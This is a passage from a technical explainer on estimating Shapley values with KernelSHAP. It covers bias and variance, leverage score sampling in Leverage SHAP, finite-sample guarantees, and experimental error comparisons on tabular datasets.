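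Unbiased KernelSHAP avoids the problem by replacing Â with its exact average A, which we can calculate without any queries. (For example, each diagonal entry is 1/2 for any number of players.) This makes the estimates less accurate. If v is additive, then b̂ = Âφ for every sample, so multiplying by Â⁻¹ returns φ exactly, however unrepresentative the sample. Multiplying by A⁻¹ instead leaves the sampling noise in place, so KernelSHAP owes its accuracy to the same correlation between Â and b̂ that obstructs the proof.

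The sample may also not determine a unique estimate. If KernelSHAP draws only {2} and {1, 3} in the three-feature example, both queries give information only about x₂, because the total fixes x₁ + x₃ once x₂ is known. Any split between features 1 and 3 then fits equally well. The probability that the estimate is not unique is 1/3 after two draws and 3^(1−m) after m. With twenty features, every sampled coalition may contain both or neither of some pair of features, and the data then determine only the pair's combined credit. The expected number of such pairs is about 0.25 after twenty draws and 0.0003 after forty.

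The probability of an undetermined sample falls quickly but never reaches zero. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that φ̂ therefore has no well-defined mean, so it can't be called biased or unbiased. A program can choose one of the solutions by convention, such as the shortest vector, but this introduces bias. In the three-feature example, the average estimate after two draws becomes (0.944, 0.528, 0.528). A finite-sample proof has to bound the probability of undetermined samples and of nearly undetermined ones, in which small misfits cause large errors in the credits.

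The estimate is still biased if the undetermined samples are left out. Take a model with four features, f = x₁·x₂·x₃, with input 1 and baseline 0 for every feature. The model ignores feature 4, so the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). At least three draws are needed to determine an estimate. If they are {1}, {2} and {3}, the model outputs 0 for each, and the regression gives the full credit of 1 to feature 4. Averaged over all samples of three that determine an estimate, weighted by their probability of being drawn, feature 4 receives −1/140 instead of 0. The size of the bias is therefore below 0.01, even though a single estimate can be off by 1 or more.

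Numerical analysts had long known how to solve a very tall regression from a small number of its rows, by drawing rows in proportion to their leverage scores. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much each row matters to the fit. But the Shapley regression has 2^n − 2 rows, one for each coalition except ∅ and N, and the usual way of computing leverage scores goes through all of them. This requires no model queries, since the rows depend only on which features are in each coalition. It is feasible for twenty features, which give about a million rows, but sixty features give more than 10^18. The standard theorems were also for regressions without a constraint on the total. KernelSHAP draws rows according to their regression weights instead, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic choice, so theorems about leverage scores did not apply to it directly.

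The refinements that make KernelSHAP work well in practice take it further from the standard proofs, which assume independent draws. When a coalition is drawn together with its complement, the two draws are not independent. If a program keeps drawing until it has a given number of distinct coalitions, the number of draws depends on which coalitions came up. Even Musco and Witter, who designed their method with a proof in mind, released a different version from the one they analysed. The version in their proof decides independently for each complementary pair whether to include it, so the number of queries is random. The released program fixes the number of coalitions of each size to meet the budget exactly. They believe the guarantee still holds for this program, but their proof does not cover it.

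Finally, theorems about sampled regression usually bound the loss rather than the error of the coefficients. In a general regression, very different coefficients can fit almost equally well. In the Shapley regression, the excess loss determines the ℓ2 error, but a percentage bound on the loss still allows a large error when no additive function fits v well. For example, the earlier odd-or-even model with twenty features outputs 1 when an odd number of them is present. All its Shapley values are 0, and the smallest loss is 0.213. An estimate whose loss is within 1 percent of this minimum can have an ℓ2 error of 0.21. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would require a loss within 0.06 percent of the minimum, and the number of rows in the standard theorems grows in inverse proportion to this percentage.

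### Bias and variance in experiments

Covert and Lee had no finite-sample bound, so they relied on a limit theorem and on measurements. If v is bounded, the law of large numbers implies that Â and b̂ approach their exact averages, so KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the Shapley values as m grows. To measure the error at finite m, they explained 100 predictions from each of three datasets, running each estimator 100 times with 256 samples, and split the mean squared error into bias and variance. KernelSHAP's bias component was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets.

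They also estimated how many samples each estimator needs for the same mean squared error, and included a fourth dataset on subtypes of breast cancer:

| Dataset | Variance, unbiased variant | Variance, KernelSHAP | Samples needed by the unbiased variant, relative to KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0208 | 0.0007 | 30 times |
| Bank marketing | 0.0125 | 0.0006 | 24 times |
| German credit | 0.2561 | 0.0002 | 1,269 times |
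| Breast cancer | – | – | 36 times |

Covert and Lee therefore recommend KernelSHAP over their own unbiased variant, although it is harder to analyse. The evidence that its bias is negligible is limited, partly because the reference values came from long runs of the estimators rather than full enumeration. On the German credit data, the measured bias of the unbiased variant was as high as 0.0026, although it is zero in theory, so 100 runs of a noisy estimator cannot reveal a small bias. KernelSHAP's runs varied much less, so its measured bias is more informative.

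In the same experiments, KernelSHAP's variance multiplied by the number of samples, m, stayed roughly constant, which suggested that the variance falls in proportion to 1/m. Covert and Lee could not prove this rate, but they used it to estimate uncertainty. Their method computes separate estimates from small batches of the sample, measures how much these differ, and scales the result to the full sample size.

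### The normal limit

Mayer and Wüthrich confirmed the rate in September 2025, a few months after the first finite-sample bound. They use the constraint to eliminate one player and then apply standard results on estimators that minimise an average loss. If v is not additive, √m(φ̂ − φ) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

J⁻¹ · I · J⁻¹.

Here J is the average of the products rrᵀ, where r is a coalition's row in the reduced regression. I is the same average, but with each product multiplied by the coalition's squared misfit under the true Shapley values. If v is additive, all misfits are 0 and the estimate is exact once the sampled coalitions give the regression a unique solution.

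One can derive a simpler formula for the whole vector from this matrix. Let R_s be the average squared misfit over coalitions of size s, and H_{n−1} again the harmonic number. For large m, the mean squared ℓ2 error is then approximately

(2H_{n−1}/m) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_{n−1}).

In the three-feature example, R₁ and R₂ are both 1/6, so the error is about 1/m. For unbiased KernelSHAP, v(S) replaces the misfit, apart from a small correction, and the error is 3.83/m. The regression has a large advantage when an additive function fits v well, which the experiments suggest is common for trained models, but the advantage can disappear. For the odd-or-even model, the best additive fit is 0 everywhere, so the misfits are as large as the values. With a thousand queries, both versions of KernelSHAP have a root-mean-square error of about 0.06 per feature for this model, compared with 0.04 for the single-query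 recipe with the best size probabilities.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the normal approximation on a game with four players and

v(S) = exp( Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ ) − 1, where β = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2).

The exact Shapley values are about (−0.603, 0.119, 0.945, −0.240). For each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536 draws, 1,000 estimates were computed, using only samples that determined a solution. Their bias was negligible, and their standard deviations closely matched the predicted ones even at 256 draws.

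This example is much easier than most explanations, because four players have only 14 coalitions besides ∅ and N. With 256 draws, each is drawn between 12 and 23 times on average, and sixteen queries would have given the exact answer. With twenty features, 256 draws reach at most 256 of about a million coalitions, so agreement in the four-player game does not show how accurate the approximation is in the larger one. In practice, a user also has to estimate the misfits from the same sample. If one additive function happens to fit all the sampled coalitions exactly, the estimated standard error is 0, however badly that function fits the rest.

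## How does leverage score sampling give a finite-sample bound?

A regression on sampled coalitions can be inaccurate when the sample contains too little information about some combination of credits, and the normal limit does not bound how often that happens. To address this, Musco and Witter sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. They found that these scores follow a simple formula in the Shapley regression, so a program can sample coalitions this way without going through all 2^n of them. Their estimator, Leverage SHAP, is a small modification of KernelSHAP with a finite-sample guarantee.

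### What a leverage score measures

In an ordinary least-squares problem, a matrix A has one row for each possible measurement, a vector b holds the results, and we want the x that minimises ‖Ax − b‖². Suppose that we know A in full but must pay for every entry of b that we read. The leverage score of a row a is the largest share of the total squared prediction that this row can account for:

ℓ(a) = max over x of (aᵀx)² / ‖Ax‖².

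*Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also gives the equivalent formula ℓ(a) = aᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹a. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores sum to the number of coefficients.

In a matrix with a thousand rows equal to (1, 0) and one row equal to (0, 1), only the last row carries information about x₂, so its leverage score is 1, while each other row has a score of 1/1,000. A uniform sample of a hundred rows misses the last row nine times out of ten. Sampling rows in proportion to their scores selects it in half of all draws, on average.

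A row's length is a poor substitute for its leverage score. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that a change of variables alters the lengths but not the fitted predictions. For example, measuring x₁ in millimetres instead of metres multiplies a column by a thousand but leaves every leverage score unchanged.

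The rows also have to be chosen at random. Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* that no short list of rows fixed in advance works for every b, because all the misfit might be in the rows on the list. In the Shapley regression, a model could be additive on every coalition except those the estimator always queries.

### The leverage score of a coalition

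The standard theorems do not cover the constraint that the players' credits add up to v(N) − v(∅). Musco and Witter remove this constraint by giving every player an equal share, (v(N) − v(∅))/n, and using regression to find only the deviations from that share, which add up to zero. The matrix P = I − **11**ᵀ/n turns any vector into such deviations by subtracting the vector's average from every entry.

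Let z again be the column of zeros and ones that marks the members of S, and let w(s) = 1/(K(s)·s(n − s)) be the regression weight of a coalition of size s. The matrix Z has a row √w(s)·zᵀ for every coalition except ∅ and N. Now set A = ZP, and let b have the entries

√w(s) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − s·(v(N) − v(∅))/n ).

The Shapley values are the equal shares plus the shortest x that minimises ‖Ax − b‖², and the smallest loss is unchanged. Gajjar and colleagues prove that some non-convex constraints require the number of queries to grow with 1/ε² instead of the usual 1/ε.

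The next step is to compute AᵀA. For two different players i and j, the entry of ZᵀZ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both. By symmetry, this is the same number c for every pair. A diagonal entry is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i. Those that also contain j contribute c, and those without j contribute 1/n, as the derivation of the KernelSHAP weights showed. Therefore ZᵀZ = I/n + c·**11**ᵀ, and since P**1** = 0,

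AᵀA = P/n.

In other words, ‖Ax‖² = ‖x‖²/n for every x whose entries add up to zero, so the full regression determines every combination of deviations equally well. On such vectors, inverting AᵀA just means multiplying by n, so a leverage score is n times the squared length of the row. For a coalition of size s, the row is √w(s) times a vector with entries 1 − s/n for members and −s/n for everyone else. The squared length of that vector is s(n − s)/n, which gives

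ℓ(S) = n · w(s) · s(n − s)/n = 1/K(s).

The leverage score of a coalition is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. The scores for each size from 1 to n − 1 add up to 1, so the scores for all sizes add up to n − 1, the number of deviations that remain free once the total is fixed. In the three-feature example, the six coalitions each have a score of 1/3. With twenty features, a coalition of one feature has a score of 1/20 and a coalition of ten has a score of 1/184,756.

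### The sampling rule

Leverage score sampling picks a size s from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then a coalition uniformly from those of that size. The regression weights each squared error by 1/(s(n − s)) to correct for how often each size is drawn. KernelSHAP instead draws sizes with probability proportional to this factor and fits without weights. In both methods, the expected sampled loss equals the full regression loss up to a constant factor.

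With twenty features, leverage score sampling gives each coalition size 5.3 percent of the draws, whereas KernelSHAP gives sizes 1 and 19 together 30 percent. A random coalition includes exactly one of a given pair of features with probability 37 percent, compared with 28 percent under KernelSHAP. After twenty draws, the expected number of pairs that no sampled coalition has separated in this way is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for KernelSHAP.

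Leverage SHAP also queries each coalition together with its complement and never queries the same coalition twice, two refinements that the SHAP library uses in some form. For a budget of m queries, it includes each complementary pair independently with probability min(1, 2C/K(s)). It searches for the C that makes the expected number of queries, including v(∅) and v(N), equal to m. The sample then contains 2C coalitions of each size on average, or all of them if there are fewer. With twenty features and m = 1,000, it contains all 40 coalitions of one or nineteen features and about 56 of each size in between. KernelSHAP's probabilities would divide the queries for those in-between sizes less evenly, with about 107 coalitions of two features and 38 of ten.

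For each coalition size, the program draws the number of pairs from a binomial distribution and then picks that many pairs of that size at random, so it doesn't have to decide separately on each of the 2^n coalitions.

### The theorem and its proof

Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs an expected number of

m = O( n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) )

queries to return an estimate with the correct total whose loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible loss. Their abstract gives the shorter form O(n log n), which treats ε and δ as constants.

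The proof is easiest to follow for m independent draws without pairing. Let a be the row of A for a sampled coalition and p its probability. Let r be its entry in b − Aφ, the weighted misfit that remains under the true Shapley values. Solving the sampled regression gives

φ̂ − φ = G⁻¹g, with G = (n/m) Σ aaᵀ/p and g = (n/m) Σ a·r/p,

where both sums run over the m draws and the inverse is taken on vectors that add up to zero. On those vectors, G equals the identity matrix on average. The average of g is zero because the misfits of a least-squares solution are orthogonal to the columns of A. The estimate is therefore accurate if G stays close to the identity and g stays short.

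Under leverage score sampling, each draw adds to G a matrix of size n‖a‖²/(mp), which equals (n − 1)/m for every coalition, so no single draw can dominate the sum. The matrix Chernoff inequality, a counterpart of Hoeffding's inequality for sums of random matrices, bounds the chance that G shrinks some vector to less than half its length. This chance falls below δ once m is on the order of n log(n/δ). For twenty features and δ = 0.01, the inequality gives about 935 queries. The bound includes the chance of drawing an undetermined or nearly undetermined sample, and such samples had made KernelSHAP hard to analyse.

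For g, the proof uses only an average. If L* is the smallest loss, the mean squared length of g is n(n − 1)L*/m. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. If G shrinks no vector by more than half, it follows that

‖φ̂ − φ‖₂² ≤ 4‖g‖² ≤ 4n(n − 1)L* / (mδ),

except with the small probability that one of the two steps fails. Excess loss is the squared ℓ2 error divided by n, so 4(n − 1)/(εδ) queries keep it below εL*. This is the source of the factor 1/δ. An exponential bound would need a limit on individual misfits, but the theorem allows any v, including one with an enormous misfit on a single rare coalition. Musco and Witter's own proof has the same structure but handles each coalition together with its complement.

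A standard trick improves the dependence on δ. *New Subset Selection Algorithms for Low Rank Approximation* (2023) describes a procedure that computes several independent solutions and returns one that is close to most of the others. The procedure measures the distance between solutions as ‖Ax − Ax′‖. For the Shapley regression, this is the ordinary distance divided by √n, so comparing solutions takes no queries.

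In a simple version, we compute nine estimates, each with a 10 percent chance of failure. For each estimate, we find the smallest distance within which at least five of the nine lie, counting itself, and we choose the estimate for which this distance is smallest. If at least five estimates have an error below some number, the chosen one has an error below three times that number. The chance that five or more fail is 0.0009. The main term of the query count is proportional to 1/δ and to 1/error², so nine estimates, each with a third of the target error, take 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 units of work, compared with 1,000 for a single estimate with δ = 0.001. The gain grows quickly as δ shrinks. For δ = 10⁻⁶, 23 estimates take 2,070 units instead of a million.

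It is harder to tell whether the logarithm of n in the theorem is necessary. Epperly and colleagues show that independent leverage score sampling needs it for some matrices. In their example, each row gives information about only one of n coefficients, so the sample must include a row from each of n groups, which takes on the order of n log n draws. In the Shapley regression, every coalition gives information about all the credits, so their example does not show that the logarithm is needed there.

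*Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification* (Chen and Price, 2017) uses a more complicated sampling method to remove the logarithm for regression in general. Musco and Witter do not see how to run such a method efficiently on a matrix with 2^n rows. Shimizu and colleagues tried it in initial experiments and found no improvement over ordinary leverage score sampling.

The proof does not cover Musco and Witter's released program, which fixes the number of coalitions sampled at each size. shapiq, an open-source library for computing Shapley values, does the same by default but also offers the random version that the proof covers. A similar guarantee probably holds for the fixed version. Shimizu and colleagues prove the usual bound, with a success probability of 99 percent, for samples of a fixed size whose draws are not too strongly positively dependent. Drawing a fixed number of items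 uniformly from each of several groups meets this condition. Complementary coalitions are always sampled together, so one would have to treat each pair as a single item before applying their theorem.

### From regression loss to Shapley values

Few users care about the regression loss itself. Musco and Witter therefore derive a corollary about the estimates: if the loss is within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum, then

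‖φ̂ − φ‖₂² ≤ εγ‖φ‖₂², where γ = ‖Aφ − b‖² / ‖Aφ‖².

The numerator of γ is the smallest loss, which comes from the part of v that no additive function can match. The denominator measures the part of v explained by differences between the players' credits. If v is additive, γ is 0.

In the three-feature example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, the smallest loss is 1/6. The Shapley values (1, 1/2, 1/2) deviate from their average by (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). The squared deviations sum to 1/6, and dividing by n = 3 gives ‖Aφ‖² = 1/18, so γ = (1/6)/(1/18) = 3. With ε = 0.05 and ‖φ‖² = 1.5, the corollary allows a squared error of up to 0.05 · 3 · 1.5 = 0.225, or an ℓ2 error of about 0.47.

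Converting the excess loss directly gives a much better bound, 0.158. The corollary is weaker because ‖φ‖² includes the equal shares, which v(∅) and v(N) already determine. Replacing φ on the right-hand side with its deviations from the equal shares makes the two bounds agree.

A large γ can mean that the model has strong interactions or that its Shapley values are nearly equal. For example, f = c·x₁ + x₂·x₃ has Shapley values (c, 1/2, 1/2). Changing c does not affect the misfits, so the smallest loss stays at 1/6 and the direct bound stays at 0.158. But γ = 3/(2c − 1)², which is 1/3 for c = 2 and 75 for c = 0.6. At c = 1/2, all three values are equal, γ is infinite, and the corollary gives no bound. The bound on the absolute error is therefore more useful for models with nearly equal Shapley values.

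The hidden coalition that rules out relative guarantees is the opposite extreme. If v is 1 on a single coalition of ten out of twenty features and 0 elsewhere, γ = K(10) − 1 = 184,755. Estimating 0 for every feature gives a loss only about five millionths above the minimum, which satisfies the theorem's bound for any reasonable ε. To force the relative squared error below 1, ε would have to be less than 1/184,755. With δ = 0.05, the term n/(εδ) alone would be about 74 million, far more queries than full enumeration needs.

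Musco and Witter also found that the relative error of every regression method they tested grew with γ, which they take as a sign that the bound's dependence on γ is not an artefact of the proof. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since small Shapley values increase both γ and the relative error.

### The count for twenty features

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues restate the guarantee for an absolute ℓ2 error below ε. In the notation used here, it takes on the order of

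n²L*/(δε²) + n log(n/δ)

queries. If the average squared misfit is at most R at every coalition size, then nL* is at most 2H_{n−1}R, so the bound grows roughly like n/ε², as it does for the single-query recipe, but with the misfits in place of the values themselves.

Suppose there are twenty features and the additive function given by the Shapley values has a root-mean-square misfit of 0.1 at every coalition size. L* is then 0.00355, and combining the Chernoff and Markov bounds from the proof for independent draws gives about 15,400 queries for an ℓ2 error below 0.05 with δ = 0.05. At ten milliseconds per query, this takes about two and a half minutes. The vector bound for the single-query recipe requires 182,000 queries, but it covers every v between 0 and 1.

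The regression bound is no use to a user who knows only that v lies between 0 and 1. If v is 0 on ∅ and N and 1 on all other coalitions, every Shapley value is 0, every misfit is 1, and L* is 0.355. The same calculation then gives more queries than full enumeration. The bound also contains a factor of 1/δ, so even with a misfit of 0.1, a failure chance of 0.001 raises the count to about 590,000 queries, compared with 376,000 for the single-query recipe.

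Leverage score sampling can be more or less accurate than KernelSHAP's sampling, depending on the model. For large m, the mean squared ℓ2 error with independent leverage score sampling is approximately n(n − 1)L*/m, by the same calculation that gave the KernelSHAP formula. For a model that multiplies two of its twenty features, this is 9.5/m, compared with 12.4/m for KernelSHAP. With a hundred features, it is 49.5/m, compared with 87/m. But if the misfits occur only in coalitions of one or nineteen out of twenty features, leverage score sampling has 2.8 times KernelSHAP's mean squared error, because it draws those coalitions less often.

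### Accuracy in experiments

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets from the SHAP library, with between 4 and 101 features. They trained boosted decision trees with the program XGBoost so that TreeSHAP could supply exact Shapley values even for the largest datasets. They compared plain KernelSHAP, the SHAP library's improved version and Leverage SHAP at budgets from 5n to 160n queries, with 100 runs each. The conference version of their paper (ICLR 2025) reports these mean relative squared ℓ2 errors, among others, for a budget of 10n:

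| Dataset | Features | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0266 | 0.0034 | 0.0003 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0553 | 0.0093 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0673 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0465 | 0.0117 | 0.0072 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0604 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.1200 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 |

Leverage SHAP had the smallest error on every dataset except the one with four features. On that dataset, 40 queries are more than enough for full enumeration, and Leverage SHAP tied with the SHAP library. Musco and Witter report an average error reduction of about 50 percent relative to the SHAP library, much of it from the datasets with few features. On the four datasets with at least 60 features, squared error was 30 to 39 percent lower, which is equivalent to 16 to 22 percent lower plain ℓ2 error. If squared error is inversely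 proportional to the number of queries, the SHAP library would need about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many queries to match Leverage SHAP on these four datasets.

On the same four datasets, the SHAP library's version had between an eighth and a quarter of plain KernelSHAP's squared error. Its refinements, which include pairing and avoiding repeated coalitions, therefore made a larger difference than the switch to leverage scores. Musco and Witter also tested Leverage SHAP without each of its own refinements and found that pairing helped in every setting, while avoiding repeated coalitions helped mainly when there were few features.

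On the Adult data, the median relative squared error of Leverage SHAP was about 0.0012, roughly a quarter of the mean, because a minority of runs did much worse. On the Communities data, the mean of 0.0156 after 1,010 queries corresponds to a typical error of about an eighth of the length of φ. All the models were boosted trees, and the ranking could differ for models with other kinds of interactions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also tested boosted trees and found no single best sampling method.

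Musco and Witter also added noise to the queries, as happens when v is averaged over a limited number of replacement rows, and Leverage SHAP was again at least as accurate as the other methods. Independent noise acts like additional misfit because no additive function can fit it, and its effect shrinks as the number of queries grows. The noise in v(∅) is an exception because the estimator queries the empty coalition only once. An error there changes the total and shifts every player's estimate by 1/n of the error on average, however large m is. Averaging over more replacement rows for this one coalition reduces the shift and adds little computation.

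## What has now been proved about KernelSHAP itself?

In 2025, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved a finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP with its original sampling of coalitions. They present it as the first theoretical guarantee for KernelSHAP. Musco and Witter had already obtained a guarantee for Leverage SHAP by changing how KernelSHAP samples coalitions. The new theorem covers both methods, as well as unbiased KernelSHAP.

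### One solution in two forms

As in the analysis of Leverage SHAP, every player first receives the equal share α = (v(N) − v(∅))/n, so only deviations that sum to zero remain to be estimated. Let Q be an n × (n − 1) matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the vector of ones, **1**. Any vector of credits with the correct total can then be written as α**1** + Qx for exactly one vector x of n − 1 numbers, and x is unconstrained.

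Let z again be the column that marks the members of a coalition S of size s, and w(s) its regression weight. The matrix U and the vector b have one row for each coalition except ∅ and N:

- the row of U is u_S = √(n·w(s)) · zᵀQ,
- the entry of b is √(n·w(s)) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − αs ).

With this scaling UᵀU = I, so the columns of U are orthonormal. A least-squares problem with orthonormal columns can be solved without inverting a matrix, because the best x is simply Uᵀb. Therefore

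φ = α**1** + Q · (the x that minimises ‖Ux − b‖²) = α**1** + QUᵀb.

The two expressions are equal when all coalitions are included, but they give different estimators when only a sample is used. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP solve the least-squares problem on the sampled rows. Unbiased KernelSHAP estimates the product Uᵀb, which is a sum over coalitions, from the sampled terms.

The product form also allows any number λ in place of α in b, because this changes b but not Uᵀb. The original unbiased KernelSHAP uses λ = 0, while KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP correspond to λ = α.

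### The theorem

Let p_S be the probability of drawing coalition S. The theorem depends on two quantities:

η = max over S of ‖u_S‖² / p_S, and ρ(y) = Σ_S ( ‖u_S‖² / p_S ) · y_S²

for any vector y with one entry per coalition. (The paper writes γ(·) for ρ(·), but γ already stands for a different ratio in the Leverage SHAP guarantee.) The squared length of u_S is the coalition's leverage score, 1/K(s). A large η means that some coalition matters much more to the fit than its chance of being drawn would suggest. The other quantity, ρ(y), is the mean squared length of a one-draw estimate of Uᵀy, so it measures sampling noise.

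Let r = b − UUᵀb be the part of b that no additive function can match. Its entries are the misfits under the true Shapley values, multiplied by √(n·w(s)) and with the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 error is below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ after

- O( ρ(r)/(δε²) + η log(n/δ) ) queries for the regression form,
- O( ρ(b)/(δε²) ) queries for the product form.

The proof for regression follows the same two steps as the proof for Leverage SHAP, a matrix inequality and then Markov's inequality. Leverage scores mattered only in the first step, where they made every draw equally influential. KernelSHAP draws medium-sized coalitions less often, so it has to give each one more influence, which raises η from 19 to 35.5 for twenty features. The matrix Chernoff inequality then requires about 1,750 draws, instead of 935, to keep the chance of a poorly determined sample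 below 1 percent.

This makes little difference to the total when ε is small. If, as before, the root-mean-square misfit is 0.1 at every coalition size and ε = δ = 0.05, the two steps together come to about 17,000 queries for KernelSHAP, compared with 15,400 for leverage score sampling.

The theorem holds for a version of KernelSHAP that draws coalitions independently and for one that decides separately for each coalition whether to include it. In the second version, no coalition appears twice, and m is the expected number of queries. The theorem does not cover the SHAP library's program, because that program pairs coalitions with their complements and neither version does.

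### Why regression pays only for the misfits

Because U has orthonormal columns, Pythagoras' theorem splits b into two parts:

‖b‖² = ‖φ − α**1**‖² + ‖r‖².

The first part comes from differences between the players' Shapley values, and the second from the misfits. Regression reproduces the first part exactly on any sample that determines a solution, so only the second causes error. The product form has sampling noise from both. With independent leverage score sampling, its mean squared ℓ2 error is exactly

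[ (n − 1)·‖r‖² + (n − 2)·‖φ − α**1**‖² ] / m,

while the error of the regression is approximately (n − 1)·‖r‖²/m for large m.

If a model depends only on the first of twenty features, r = 0 and regression is exact. The product form still has a mean squared error of 17.1/m, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.03 per feature after a thousand queries. If all Shapley values are equal, the second term is zero and regression has no advantage over the product form.

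In the three-feature example, unbiased KernelSHAP does worse than regression mostly because it doesn't subtract the straight line αs. Subtracting it requires no extra queries and reduces the error from 3.83/m to 1.17/m, close to regression's 1/m.

### What the theorem gives for a bounded model

Suppose we know only that |v(S)| is at most C for every coalition. The number v(∅) + αs is a weighted average of v(∅) and v(N), so it also lies between −C and C, and the bracket in each entry of b is at most 2C in magnitude. The factors n·w(s) for all coalitions of one size add up to n/(s(n − s)), and summing over the sizes gives 2H_{n−1}, where H is again the harmonic number. Therefore

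‖b‖² ≤ 8C²·H_{n−1},

which grows like C² ln n.

Under leverage score sampling ρ(b) = (n − 1)·‖b‖², so the product form needs at most

8C²(n − 1)·H_{n−1} / (δε²)

queries. The bound for regression is of the same order, n log n/(δε²), because ‖r‖ is at most ‖b‖. For twenty features and v between 0 and 1, we can subtract 1/2 from every value and set C = 1/2. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.08 million queries, slightly more than full enumeration. The vector inequality gives 182,000 for the single-query recipe, mainly because its bound grows with ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ.

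As with Leverage SHAP, the regression theorem gives small query counts only for models with small misfits, and a user cannot compute ‖b‖ or ‖r‖ without querying every coalition.

### Which coalition sizes to sample

Chen and colleagues compare KernelSHAP's distribution and leverage score sampling with an intermediate distribution. In the intermediate distribution, the probability of size s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), which is optimal for the single-query recipe.

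To compare the distributions for regression, let R_s again be the average squared misfit over coalitions of size s. In each case ρ(r) is a weighted sum of the R_s, and only the weights differ:

| Sampling | Weight of R_s in ρ(r) | Sizes 1 and 19 of 20 | Size 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 2H_{n−1} | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Intermediate | n·B/√(s(n − s)) | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| Leverage | n(n − 1)/(s(n − s)) | 20.0 | 3.8 |

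Here B is the sum of 1/√(s(n − s)) over all sizes s, which is 2.49 for twenty players. Under kernel sampling, ρ(r)/m equals the large-sample error formula derived earlier for KernelSHAP, so the finite-sample bound and the normal limit depend on the same property of the model.

If the average squared misfit is the same at every coalition size, kernel and leverage sampling are equally accurate, and intermediate sampling does 8 percent better for twenty features. For a model that multiplies two of its twenty features, the mean squared error is about 9.5/m with leverage sampling, 10.2/m with intermediate sampling, and 12.4/m with kernel sampling.

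With n features, kernel sampling can be worse than leverage sampling by a factor of order log n or better by a factor of order n/log n. Intermediate sampling can be better than leverage sampling by a factor of order √n, and when n is large its ρ(r) is never more than about 1.6 times that of leverage sampling. Intermediate sampling is therefore the safest of the three for someone who knows nothing about the misfits.

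### An example described in two opposite ways

Chen and colleagues construct a model to show that leverage score sampling can do badly. The model's output depends only on the number of features present. It is linear in that number, with a quadratic term added at the few smallest and few largest coalition sizes. The Shapley values are all equal, and the quadratic term is exactly the misfit. The misfit is largest when only a few features are absent, and leverage score sampling rarely draws such coalitions. They calculate that ρ(r) is of order n for leverage score sampling, √n for intermediate sampling and log n for kernel sampling.

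A simpler model shows the same effect. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of 1,000 features is absent, and 0 otherwise. All Shapley values are 0, and ρ(r) is 1,000 with leverage sampling, about 97 with intermediate sampling and 15 with kernel sampling.

Li and colleagues cite the original example as evidence that intermediate sampling can be worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √n. But Chen and colleagues state in the final version of their paper that kernel and intermediate sampling significantly outperform leverage sampling on this example. The calculation supports this, so Li and colleagues appear to have reversed the comparison.

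They also point out that the function in the example grows in proportion to n, while their own bounds assume that |v| is at most a constant C. This growth comes only from the slope of the straight line. Setting the slope to zero makes the function bounded and leaves the misfits unchanged. The bounded example is still consistent with their bounds, because it requires only on the order of n queries, and the bounds allow leverage sampling on the order of n log n queries for a bounded function at fixed ε and δ.

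Sampling without replacement can remove the problem, because a coalition that is certain to be included adds no sampling noise. In the model with 1,000 features, all misfits are in the 1,000 coalitions that lack exactly one feature. Kernel sampling includes all of these coalitions once the budget reaches about 15,000 queries, but leverage sampling needs about a million.

### Experiments on tabular data

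Chen and colleagues tested twelve estimators, one for each combination of the three distributions, the two forms, and sampling with or without replacement, as well as the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. For each of eight tabular datasets with up to 101 features, they trained boosted trees and explained one prediction relative to one baseline row, using 100 random seeds. A tree algorithm computed the exact Shapley values. All twelve estimators used paired sampling, which the theorem does not cover.

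The following are median relative squared ℓ2 errors, in millionths, for sampling with replacement. The budget was 64 queries for Adult and 16,384 for the other datasets:

| Dataset (features) | SHAP library | Product form, leverage | Regression, kernel | Regression, intermediate | Regression, leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 22,100 | 208,000 | 6,520 | 5,720 | 5,090 |
| Correlated (60) | 2,170 | 8,300 | 48.9 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
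| NHANES (79) | 2,530 | 5,880 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 50.2 |
| Communities (101) | 1,040 | 11,700 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

On the Communities data, the squared error of the product form is about 1,500 times that of regression. The theorem would lead us to expect a large gap like this if an additive function fits the model closely.

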